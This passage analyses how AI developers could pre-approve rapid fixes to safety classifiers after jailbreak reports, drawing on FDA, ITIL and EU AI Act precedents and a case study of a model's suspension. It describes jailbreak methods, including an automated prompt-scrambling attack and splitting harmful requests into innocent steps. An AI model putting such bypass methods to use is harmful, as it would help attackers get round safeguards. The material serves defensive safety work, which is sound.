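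If a jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, even an hour's delay in fully releasing the fix might be too long. The developer could give everyone the fix at once and accept that some harmless requests will fail, provided that engineers are watching and can reverse it within minutes. This is reasonable for a classifier that can at worst refuse too much, but it would be reckless for a change that could switch off the other safeguards.

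## Writing the advance approval

A developer that wants to release a fix within hours has to choose the tests, the trial and the grounds for reversing the fix before anyone reports a vulnerability. It has to write them down clearly enough for a tired engineer to follow at night. Medical regulators, IT departments and EU lawmakers have written rules that allow certain changes without a new approval each time.

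### Plans for changing medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect how safe or effective the device is. This is awkward for manufacturers of devices that contain AI, who want to retrain their models as they collect more data. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

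FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans for AI devices. A plan has three parts, which FDA described at length in the December 2024 edition of the same guidance:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the changed device should perform.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
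3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The agency recommends that a plan contain a few specific changes, each with its own test. A plan might cover retraining that makes the device more accurate, support for new makes of camera, or sometimes use in a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use, and a plan can rarely extend it to new medical purposes, because reviewers would struggle to judge beforehand whether it would still be safe.

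One of FDA's invented examples resembles a safety classifier. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the maker can retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided it still catches almost as many real emergencies as the original version. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to offer that improvement as a feature, because the plan included no tests of it. In another example, the maker of ventilator software retrains it for a purpose the plan covers, but judges the results against a different reference standard from the plan's. That change also needs a new submission.

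If a change fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record it and leave the change out. If the maker departs from the plan, the agency may treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the final guidance includes a flowchart for deciding these questions. An AI developer's night staff could use a similar flowchart.

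The U.S. Code also lets the agency approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't sell an unsafe device by promising to improve it later. AI developers likewise shouldn't release a model with weak safeguards just because they expect to fix jailbreaks quickly.

The comparison is limited because a device maker can wait until its improvement passes every test, and patients don't try to fool their heart monitors. The agency also doesn't intend to review changes again if the maker followed the plan. An AI safety fix should be reviewed again, because staff built it in a hurry and attackers will immediately try to get round it.

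### Standard changes and the EU rule

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, distinguishes three kinds of change. A normal change needs assessment and approval before it goes ahead. An emergency change goes through a faster version of the same process. A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood procedure that the organisation has already approved, such as replacing a faulty laptop. Reviewers assess the procedure's risk when it is written, and again only if it changes. Many organisations also want the procedure to have worked several times as a normal change before they approve it in advance.

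In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers used a routine procedure of this kind on a type of firewall rule that nobody had tried it on before. A standard change should therefore specify what it applies to as well as the steps. Standard changes work much better for adjusting a classifier's threshold, which is the same act each time, than for retraining.

The EU AI Act deals with changes whose results are harder to foresee. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment. Those documents must also explain how the system will keep meeting the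 requirements as it changes.

Providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so the reviewer may be a colleague of the engineers. General-purpose models mostly come under other parts of the Act, so this rule is only a precedent for a jailbreak fix.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees beforehand | What needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Each planned change, its tests and pass marks, and the combined risks | A significant change outside the plan, different test methods, and usually any change to the plan |
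| ITIL standard change | The full procedure and a risk assessment, often with a record of past uses | Any change to the procedure |
| EU AI Act | Documents describing the planned changes and how the system will stay compliant | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose |

An AI developer can borrow most from the medical plan, because it explains in detail how to approve a retrained model before it exists.

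### What the approval has to settle

The approval should describe the failure in terms staff can check when a report comes in, and specify exactly which parts of the system the fix may change. "Make the classifier stricter" is too loose, because an engineer could do that by lowering the threshold, retraining the classifier or replacing it, and reviewers may have tested only one of these.

Reviewers should set numerical pass marks before the classifier is finished. Otherwise, people under pressure will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets.

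Limits on side effects need a fixed point of comparison. The FDA asks device makers to test each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. Without the comparison to the original, small losses can build up unnoticed. If six fixes each add 0.05 percentage points of wrongly blocked requests, each can pass when compared with the version before it, even though the total increase is 0.3 points. The size of the limit depends on how dangerous the flaw is, and the inequality for weighing delay against bad fixes helps set it.

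Two people should have to approve a fix before it goes out, and at least one of them should not have helped build it. One person should be able to reverse it, because the developer already knows the old classifier's weaknesses, while a faulty new one may be doing damage that nobody has measured.

The permission to release fixes should expire, since attackers and models both change. But if a fix itself expires automatically, the old flaw returns on a date nobody chose for safety reasons, possibly just because a review was late. When the later review is overdue, it is better to leave the fix in place and suspend the permission to release more like it. The company still has a strong reason to finish the review.

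That review should be as thorough as an ordinary one, and the reviewers should see the failed attempts as well as the version that passed. They can then adopt, replace or remove the fix.

### An approval for a classifier update

The company here is invented. It handles 20 million requests a day, and its safety committee signs this approval on 15 January:

1. **Failure covered.** Staff have graded a jailbreak as serious, and two of them have reproduced it. It obtains forbidden help with cyberattacks through ordinary text requests. Attacks that use tools or uploaded files are not covered, and neither are biological or chemical weapons.
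2. **Permitted fix.** Engineers may retrain the request classifier on the reported jailbreak and up to 5,000 machine-written imitations, using the training procedure that the committee tested in January. They may not change the main model, the system prompt or any other safeguard.
3. **Tests of blocking.** The new classifier must stop all of 300 new variants, written by someone who did not work on the training data. A skilled tester must then attack it for four hours without success.
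4. **Limits on side effects.** The fix may add at most 0.05 percentage points of wrongly blocked requests. To show this, the new classifier must block none of 6,000 randomly chosen harmless requests that the current one allows. It must also allow all of 600 prepared harmless questions about coding and security. Together, fixes under this approval may add at most 0.1 points to the January rate. Engineers get two attempts, with fresh tests for the second, and then the fix goes to ordinary review.
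5. **Who may use it.** The safety engineer on duty and the incident manager must both sign the test results before release. Either may reverse the fix alone.
6. **Rollout and rollback.** The fix goes to 5% of accounts for an hour, half of accounts for another hour, and then everyone. Staff restore the old classifier if they find more than 20 harmless requests among those newly blocked in the first hour, or if the classifier stops responding.
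7. **Expiry.** The approval ends on 15 April. It ends sooner if the company changes the main model, if staff have to reverse a fix, or if a variant of a covered jailbreak gets past one.
8. **Full review.** The committee reviews each fix within five working days of release. If it misses the deadline, the fix stays in place, but nobody may use the approval again until the review is finished.

The limit of 20 in clause 6 comes from the same 0.05 percentage points. About 41,700 requests reach 5% of accounts in an hour, and 0.05% of those is about 21.

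Clause 7 is strict enough that the approval might survive only one or two uses.

If the automated tests take an hour, the fix reaches everyone about seven hours after engineers finish building it.

### How many tests are enough

At 20 million requests a day, a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the share of requests wrongly blocked would mean 10,000 more wrongly blocked each day. The company needs to know how well a much smaller test can rule out an increase of that size.

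Suppose the new classifier wrongly blocks a share p of the harmless requests that the old one allowed. The chance of seeing no such block in n of these requests, chosen at random, is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The company therefore needs about 6,000 requests with no new false block to support a limit of 0.05%, and about 300 attack variants with no success to support an attack success rate below 1%.

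Both results hold at 95% confidence, meaning that a classifier exactly at the limit would pass only one time in 20. People often misread this as a 95% chance that a classifier that has passed is acceptable, but that chance also depends on how often engineers produce bad classifiers.

The figure also applies to a single attempt. If engineers trained five versions, all exactly at the limit, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed (1 − 0.95⁵). With the two attempts in clause 4, the chance is about 10%. Reusing the same test requests would be worse, because engineers could learn which ones to allow. The FDA asks device makers how they will keep test data away from the people who train the model, and how they will prevent repeated testing from revealing the answers.

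The test can also fail good classifiers. One that wrongly blocks an extra 0.02% of requests is well inside the limit, but it has only a 30% chance of getting through 6,000 requests without a new false block. With 60,000 requests, staff could accept up to 20 new false blocks at the same level of confidence, and this classifier would pass about 99% of the time. The invented company receives that many requests in just over four minutes. It could run the new classifier in a shadow deployment, which blocks nothing, and have staff read the requests that only the new classifier would block. The Frontier Model Forum notes that letting people read users' requests raises privacy concerns, so the company should limit who does this. A company with this much traffic should use the larger test and keep the smaller one for when it can't collect enough live requests.

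Relaxing the attack test in the same way would be a mistake. A false block usually affects one request, but an attacker who finds a working variant can reuse and share it. If one of the 300 variants succeeds, the engineers should use it as a new training example.

#### When the samples mislead

The arithmetic holds only if the company draws its test requests at random from the requests it will receive. Suppose that the new classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of coding requests and nothing else. If only 1% of the 6,000 test requests are about coding, the classifier has a 74% chance of passing. If coding makes up 30% of real traffic, the same classifier blocks an extra 0.15% of all requests, or 30,000 a day, which is three times the limit. The 600 prepared questions in clause 4 are meant to catch this, and a classifier that blocks 0.5% of such questions would pass all 600 only about 5% of the time.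 But the questions help only if they resemble the coding questions that users ask.

The problem is worse with attacks. If a language model writes 300 variants by rewording ten basic tricks 30 times each, and rewording makes no difference, the company has only ten separate pieces of evidence. Even if all ten tricks fail, up to 26% of such tricks could still work, again at 95% confidence.

Real attackers also look for methods that work and drop the others, rather than choosing at random. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that test results may depend on how closely the conditions match real use, including attackers' financial incentives, their tools and any limits on how fast they can send requests. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. The Forum also warns that people can split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spread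 it across several accounts. Three hundred single prompts would test neither method, so "below 1%" can apply only to attacks like those in the sample. The four hours with a skilled tester are meant to cover some of the other attacks, though no formula can turn the tester's findings into a percentage.

### What developers have published

Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to make immediate preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks is still the most specific public promise of a fast response. The company's example of such a jailbreak is one that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. If that example is typical, the promise takes effect only after the harm has started. A universal jailbreak that a researcher reported privately might not qualify, although it would be an ideal chance to act early.

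Anthropic has also promised to have staff monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours. When it builds new safeguards in response to significant jailbreaks, it will share them with the US government so that officials can test them independently. Government testing would be a useful addition to clause 8, because the company's own committee would no longer be the only judge. But in the announcement, Anthropic gives no deadline for these tests and doesn't explain what would happen if a safeguard failed.

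METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve AI companies had published by December 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies nine elements that many of the policies share. All twelve policies describe safeguards for models in use, and nine of them set conditions for halting a deployment. None of the shared elements is a procedure for repairing a safeguard after someone has broken it. Most of the policies concentrate on how strong safeguards must be before a model with dangerous abilities goes into service. OpenAI, for example, commits to holding back a model that reaches its "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Google DeepMind organises its framework around levels of capability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards.

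Individual policies can go further than the shared elements. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared required the company to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to prevent catastrophic misuse, and suggested rapid patching as one way to do so. This set a standard for the result but did not give the staff on duty a particular fix to use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes repairs made after testers broke the company's safeguards, but that record does not authorize future repairs.

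The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similar. In the passage that METR quotes, companies agree to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents but leaves the choice of fix to the developer.

The Frontier Model Forum comes a little closer to a menu of responses. It describes developers who block an answer, end a session, send a case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contact the police, depending on how serious the behaviour is. But these responses deal with one user and don't fix the broken safeguard.

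No leading developer appears to have published a list of safety fixes that its staff may release under advance approval. Some may have private lists, and they would have good reason not to publish every detail, since an attacker who knew the lowest permitted threshold could design a jailbreak to score just below it. Device makers have a similar but milder problem with trade secrets. The FDA recommends that they publish a summary of the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance each change must achieve, but lets them leave out the secrets. An AI developer could likewise publish who may release a fix, what kinds of test it must pass and how soon a full review follows, and keep the thresholds and test prompts private.

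## Receiving a report and judging its severity

A developer can use an advance approval only after a report reaches someone who can tell that the approval covers it. Many companies make this difficult. Some have no channel for receiving reports, and others accept reports about ordinary security bugs but reject those about jailbreaks.

### Which reports companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Among the companies that make the underlying models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

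A policy that mentions AI may still exclude many of the failures a researcher finds. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded five kinds of report.

| Kind of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

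The numbers are small, and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier, so some companies have probably changed their rules. Under these policies, companies accept a report when an attacker can reach somebody else's data, and often exclude it when a user has only made the model produce something it shouldn't. Google explained that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That test is sensible for most software bugs, but it works badly for a jailbreak that helps someone attack a hospital's computers, because the victims are outside the session and may never have used the product.

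Data leaks are among the best candidates for advance approval, so they are also among the failures companies are most willing to hear about. Jailbreaks are harder to fix in advance and to report.

Even where a channel exists, the first reply may be slow. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI commit to a response timeline, compared with 31% of the others. Some companies allow themselves 90 days. Approval to release a fix within hours helps little if nobody opens the report for a month.

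When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it gave researchers another way to report possible cyber jailbreaks, through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for many companies. Anthropic also published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, so researchers can check whether an answer breaks the rules before reporting it. The list includes ransomware and exploit development (building working attacks on a vulnerability), but not debugging. A trick that reveals the system prompt doesn't count as a cyber jailbreak, since Anthropic publishes those prompts.

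Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models could not have found it, and as low-risk if they could. But a classifier can't separate these cases based on a request like "check this code for flaws", because nobody yet knows what flaws the code contains. Anthropic's safety margin therefore also covers much of the low-risk work. A researcher who gets past the block may have found a real bypass that leads only to harmless help, which is what Anthropic says happened in June.

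### What a report needs to contain

Reporting forms vary widely. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them, from developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven. Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the route by which the person reached it, and the person's location, which determines the local law. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave an open box for everything else. To match a report to an approved fix, staff would need a little more:

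| Detail | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Check that the approval covers this model and its current classifier |
| Access route, such as the developer's app or another company's product | Find out which system prompt and safeguards applied |
| Tools and files in use | Rule out attacks that the approval excludes |
| Exact prompts, and how many attempts succeeded | Repeat the attack and look up the score the classifier gave it |
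| Whether the technique is already public | Judge how soon others will use it |

Suppose a researcher sends the invented company from the sample approval a screenshot of attack code and the words "your model wrote this". The approval doesn't apply if the model was using tools, and staff can't tell whether it was, so they have to write back and wait. If the researcher had instead sent the prompts, named the version, and explained that the attack used plain text and worked in seven of ten attempts, two engineers could have reproduced it the same afternoon.

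Developers can sometimes fill gaps in a report from their own records. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule to keep customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. But with the later Fable 5.1, eligible business customers can have Anthropic keep none of their data. If an attack happens on one of those accounts, staff will depend much more on what the customer or the researcher sends.

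FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is designed to collect these details without tiring the people who report. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and stops, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, it shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and a full report can have up to 30.

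The result is a structured file that software can read, and the reporter can send it to several developers at once. A developer could use it to automatically check whether an existing approval covers the model and access route in the report. A person would still need to reproduce the attack.

Security researchers tested early versions of the form by re-reporting flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues then changed confusing terms. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longer forms help the recipient but discourage reporters, and a form with six compulsory fields could still produce many reports that staff can't match to anything.

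### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After staff reproduce a jailbreak, they must grade its severity to determine whether an approval that covers only serious jailbreaks applies. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only help with cyberattacks. Its levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

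Staff score the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at an expert's level, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
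- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks.

Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of expert prompting but produces an attack few human experts could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

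Staff add the four scores to get the severity level. But if capability gain is zero, they stop there and record the jailbreak as CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is.

Staff may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because a single answer revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open flaw. The rule against lowering the level would be useful in an advance approval, because a manager worried about complaints over false positives couldn't just reclassify a level 3 jailbreak as level 2. The manager could still dispute the individual scores, however, and a zero for capability gain determines the level regardless of the other scores.

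#### The same behaviour on two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used logging tool that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given attackers something new and dangerous. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the level drops to CJS-0 even though the model has done the same thing.

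A grade can therefore go out of date, so an approval tied to a grade should state which models and tools staff must compare against. The comparison also takes time, because staff have to give the same task to several other models and judge the answers. A developer could shorten it from days to hours by keeping standard tasks and access to rivals' models ready.

The rule for scoring discoverability needs to be clearer. A technique gets the highest score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. A simple trick that a researcher has reported privately meets both criteria. The higher score is safer because someone else could still find the trick, as the Linux kernel's developers learned from duplicate reports.

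New attack methods can change this score too. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI developed in February 2026. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses, then scrambles the text at random until some get through. The attacker tries different additions to the prompts, keeps those that let a larger share through, and gradually removes the scrambling. By the end, the prompts read normally and the model answers them. The attacker needs only the model's replies, so a jailbreak that used to take months of specialist work might become much easier to find.

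### What CNAS would measure instead

CNAS, writing for the US government, proposed its own four axes on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and grade them.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Nearest axis on Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many in several fields | Breadth, but only for cyberattacks |
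| Depth | Whether it works for a single question, a conversation, or long work by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the answers are, including whether people could get them elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

CNAS gives no scores and no rule for combining its axes, so an engineer on duty could not use them to decide whether an approval applies. Anthropic's draft is closer to usable, but UK AISI's tests of Fable 5 show that CNAS is right to treat depth separately.

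According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), UK AISI's testers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack with tools. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, though they were still adapting the method when the model was released. UK AISI called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods.

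A grade given to this jailbreak on the first afternoon would have been out of date by the end of the week, so a developer should grade a jailbreak again whenever someone extends it. A jailbreak's depth also affects which fix will work. A classifier that checks single requests might stop individual harmful questions but miss an attack spread over fifty harmless-looking steps.

Three days after publishing the card, Anthropic stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that the jailbreaks disclosed to it were benign or minor. The first claim is consistent with the card, which defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. The second is harder to reconcile with answers about exploitation, unless Anthropic considers single answers minor because attackers could get similar help from other models.

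### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was available for less than four days before the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Companies begin contacting senior US officials about Fable 5 |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
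| Friday 12 June, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic has shut down Fable 5 |
| Monday 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff are due to meet the Commerce Department |
| Friday 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The alarm began when researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. CNAS goes further, saying that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic understood that the government had been told of only one potential jailbreak.

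Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source saying the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. The Decoder instead reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details either. By that evening, the company had seen a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

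Anthropic may have spent much of the critical day without the information that a good report contains. An engineer told only of "a national security threat" can't reproduce the problem or look up its classifier score.

Because Anthropic could not check nationality, it blocked access for everyone. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the controls would also exclude UK AISI, which had been testing the disputed safeguards.

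#### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

According to the Miami Herald, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused." An unnamed official made a similar complaint in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, but a source close to the company told the outlet that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

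According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". That is accurate, since no fix appeared before the directive and Anthropic resisted withdrawing the model. But declining to shut down a product within hours is different from declining to repair it, and the only public evidence on whether Anthropic refused a repair is each side's own account.

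### How serious the jailbreak was

Fortune (2026) reports that administration officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Sacks described its source as a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. The officials' worry was understandable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone could remove the safeguards from Fable 5, anyone with an account might get the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few partners.

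Anthropic denied that the jailbreak had done this. It said the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen in the demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic later found that weaker models besides Opus 4.8 could match the examples in Amazon's report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

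Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report, agreed. She described the technique as "Defense Oriented Prompting", something defenders do, rather than a jailbreak. She also called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Her opinion carries weight, though Anthropic chose her and asked her to read the report.

On these facts, the examples in the report would score very low for capability gain, possibly zero. That is strong evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. The same prompts, used on harder code, might have produced something that no weaker model could find.

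Thezvi suggested an experiment to test whether the reported jailbreak gives attackers a new capability. It would use real software with an unpatched vulnerability that Mythos found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group would attack the software using Fable 5 and the reported technique, while another would use the weaker models. If the first group did better, the jailbreak would give attackers a new capability. Neither group would know where the flaw is, because a weaker model may find it easily once someone points it to the right file.

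Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement does not describe a test like this one. The government has not published evidence that the technique went further than Amazon's examples. The public record therefore favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it does not establish what a more determined attacker might have obtained. Two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

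Anthropic's scale would have shown the two sides which test to run, but it would not have ended their argument, because they disagreed about capability gain, the axis that can reduce the rest of the score to zero. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and its rules favor the company's side, which is one reason to have someone else do the scoring.

### The new classifier and the false positives

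Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and retrained its classifier to block the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures from their tests.

The June classifier caused more false positives in routine coding. At launch, all of Fable 5's safeguards together had intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic, and many users already found them too broad. Anthropic has not said how much the June classifier added, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have stayed within a limit like the 0.05 percentage points in the sample approval.

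Anthropic reduced the problem in September, when it released Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. The classifiers had become more precise, but Anthropic had also changed the rules to allow Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Suppose interventions fell from ten to four. If three of the six that disappeared had been triggered by vulnerability searches that Anthropic now permits, better classifiers would account for only the other three. Anthropic doesn't give the real split.

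Anthropic adds in the new model's system card that the cyber safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still trigger more often than those on its Opus 5 model. The comparison with Fable 5 at launch is more useful because that version predates the June fix, and it suggests that users have recovered what they lost in June.

Amazon's report did not involve the biology classifiers, which are separate. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that an update had cut the number of biology questions that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model by about 85%. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the rules that define forbidden biology, consulted experts, produced new training data, and retrained and checked the classifier. The update mostly helped people with everyday medical or educational questions. Fable 5 still passes professional research questions in subjects such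 as virology to the weaker model.

Under the changed cyber rules, Fable 5.1 may openly identify vulnerabilities, which is most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. Only demonstrating an exploit would still clearly break the rules. The June fix may still have been necessary at the time, since by September Anthropic had studied the technique for months and other available models had become more capable. But the emergency concerned behaviour that the company stopped trying to prevent within three months, so a committee that approves fixes in advance should also check that its list of forbidden behaviour is still right.

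### Which days an advance approval could have saved

Anthropic has not said how much of the eighteen days before the government lifted the controls went to each of building, testing and talks, so any estimate of the time saved is an inference.

Suppose, for illustration, that after the shutdown engineers needed six days to build the classifier, Anthropic's reviewers needed two, CAISI needed three, and the remaining talks took seven. Advance approval inside Anthropic would have saved at most the two days of internal review. It would have saved no time if the talks were going on at the same time and would have lasted until 30 June anyway.

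The talks were probably the larger obstacle, since they covered more than a classifier test could settle. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking who said the matter might come down to "an attitude fix", since perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the agreement of 30 June also included wider cooperation with the government.

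Including the government in the approval beforehand might have helped more. CAISI and Anthropic could have agreed in May on the tests a new classifier must pass after a reported jailbreak, and on how soon service would resume once it passed. Officials would then have had less to negotiate in June, though they might still have refused to follow the agreement in what they regarded as a national security emergency.

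While Fable 5 was switched off after 12 June, attackers could not use the jailbreak on it. A faster fix in that period would not have protected anyone from the jailbreak, but it would have helped customers who wanted the model back.

Anthropic had a better opportunity in the hours before the directive. If it had already approved a temporary mitigation, it could have offered officials an option between leaving Fable 5 alone and withdrawing it, such as having Opus 4.8 answer every request to search code for flaws until the classifier was ready. This would not have prevented the behaviour in Amazon's report, since Opus 4.8 was capable of it too. But officials feared that the bypass gave access to abilities that only the Mythos-level model had, and that model would no longer have answered requests to search code for flaws. Programmers would have lost the stronger model for some of their work,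 which is tolerable for a few days.

There are two reasons to doubt that this would have happened. Anthropic needed enough detail to know which requests to redirect, but its source says the government gave none in its 1 p.m. call. The company also considered the jailbreak minor, so it would not have used an approval reserved for serious ones.

A developer could write the approval to allow for disagreement about severity. If a government agency or another named partner reports a jailbreak as severe and supplies the prompts, staff could release the temporary mitigation at once and debate the grade afterwards. The usual conditions on rollback and false positives would still apply, so that a mistaken partner could not repeatedly disrupt the service. If Anthropic had had such a clause and received the Amazon prompts by Friday morning, it might have avoided the whole suspension, though the clause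 would have saved no days if officials had insisted on withdrawal anyway.

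## Setting the disclosure date and warning others

A developer that fixes a jailbreak in a day has protected its own users, as long as the fix holds, and has much less reason to keep the jailbreak secret. But the same technique can work on several developers' models, as "Inception" did, and other developers may still need the secrecy because some may take weeks longer to fix it. A fast fix may therefore make one developer willing to publish earlier without making it safe for everyone.

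### One jailbreak and three developers

Suppose a researcher reports the same jailbreak to three developers on day 0. Developer A has advance approval for the type of fix needed and releases it on day 1. B releases its fix on day 10 and C on day 30. Their days of exposure add up to 41 (1 + 10 + 30). The publication date determines how many of those days come after any attacker can read about the technique.

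| Technique published on | Days of exposure while it is secret | Days of exposure while it is public |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 3 | 38 |
| Day 10 | 21 | 20 |
| Day 30 | 41 | 0 |

Suppose an exposed model causes 1 unit of harm a day while the technique is secret and 10 units a day once it is public. Publishing on day 1 then leads to 383 units of harm, publishing on day 10 to 221, and publishing on day 30 to 41.

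Publishing before C has finished can reduce harm only if it makes C work faster or helps people protect themselves. Otherwise, waiting for C is always best. With these numbers, C would have to speed up a great deal. If the researcher publishes on day 10, C must finish by day 12 to match the harm from waiting (21 + 2 × 10 = 41).

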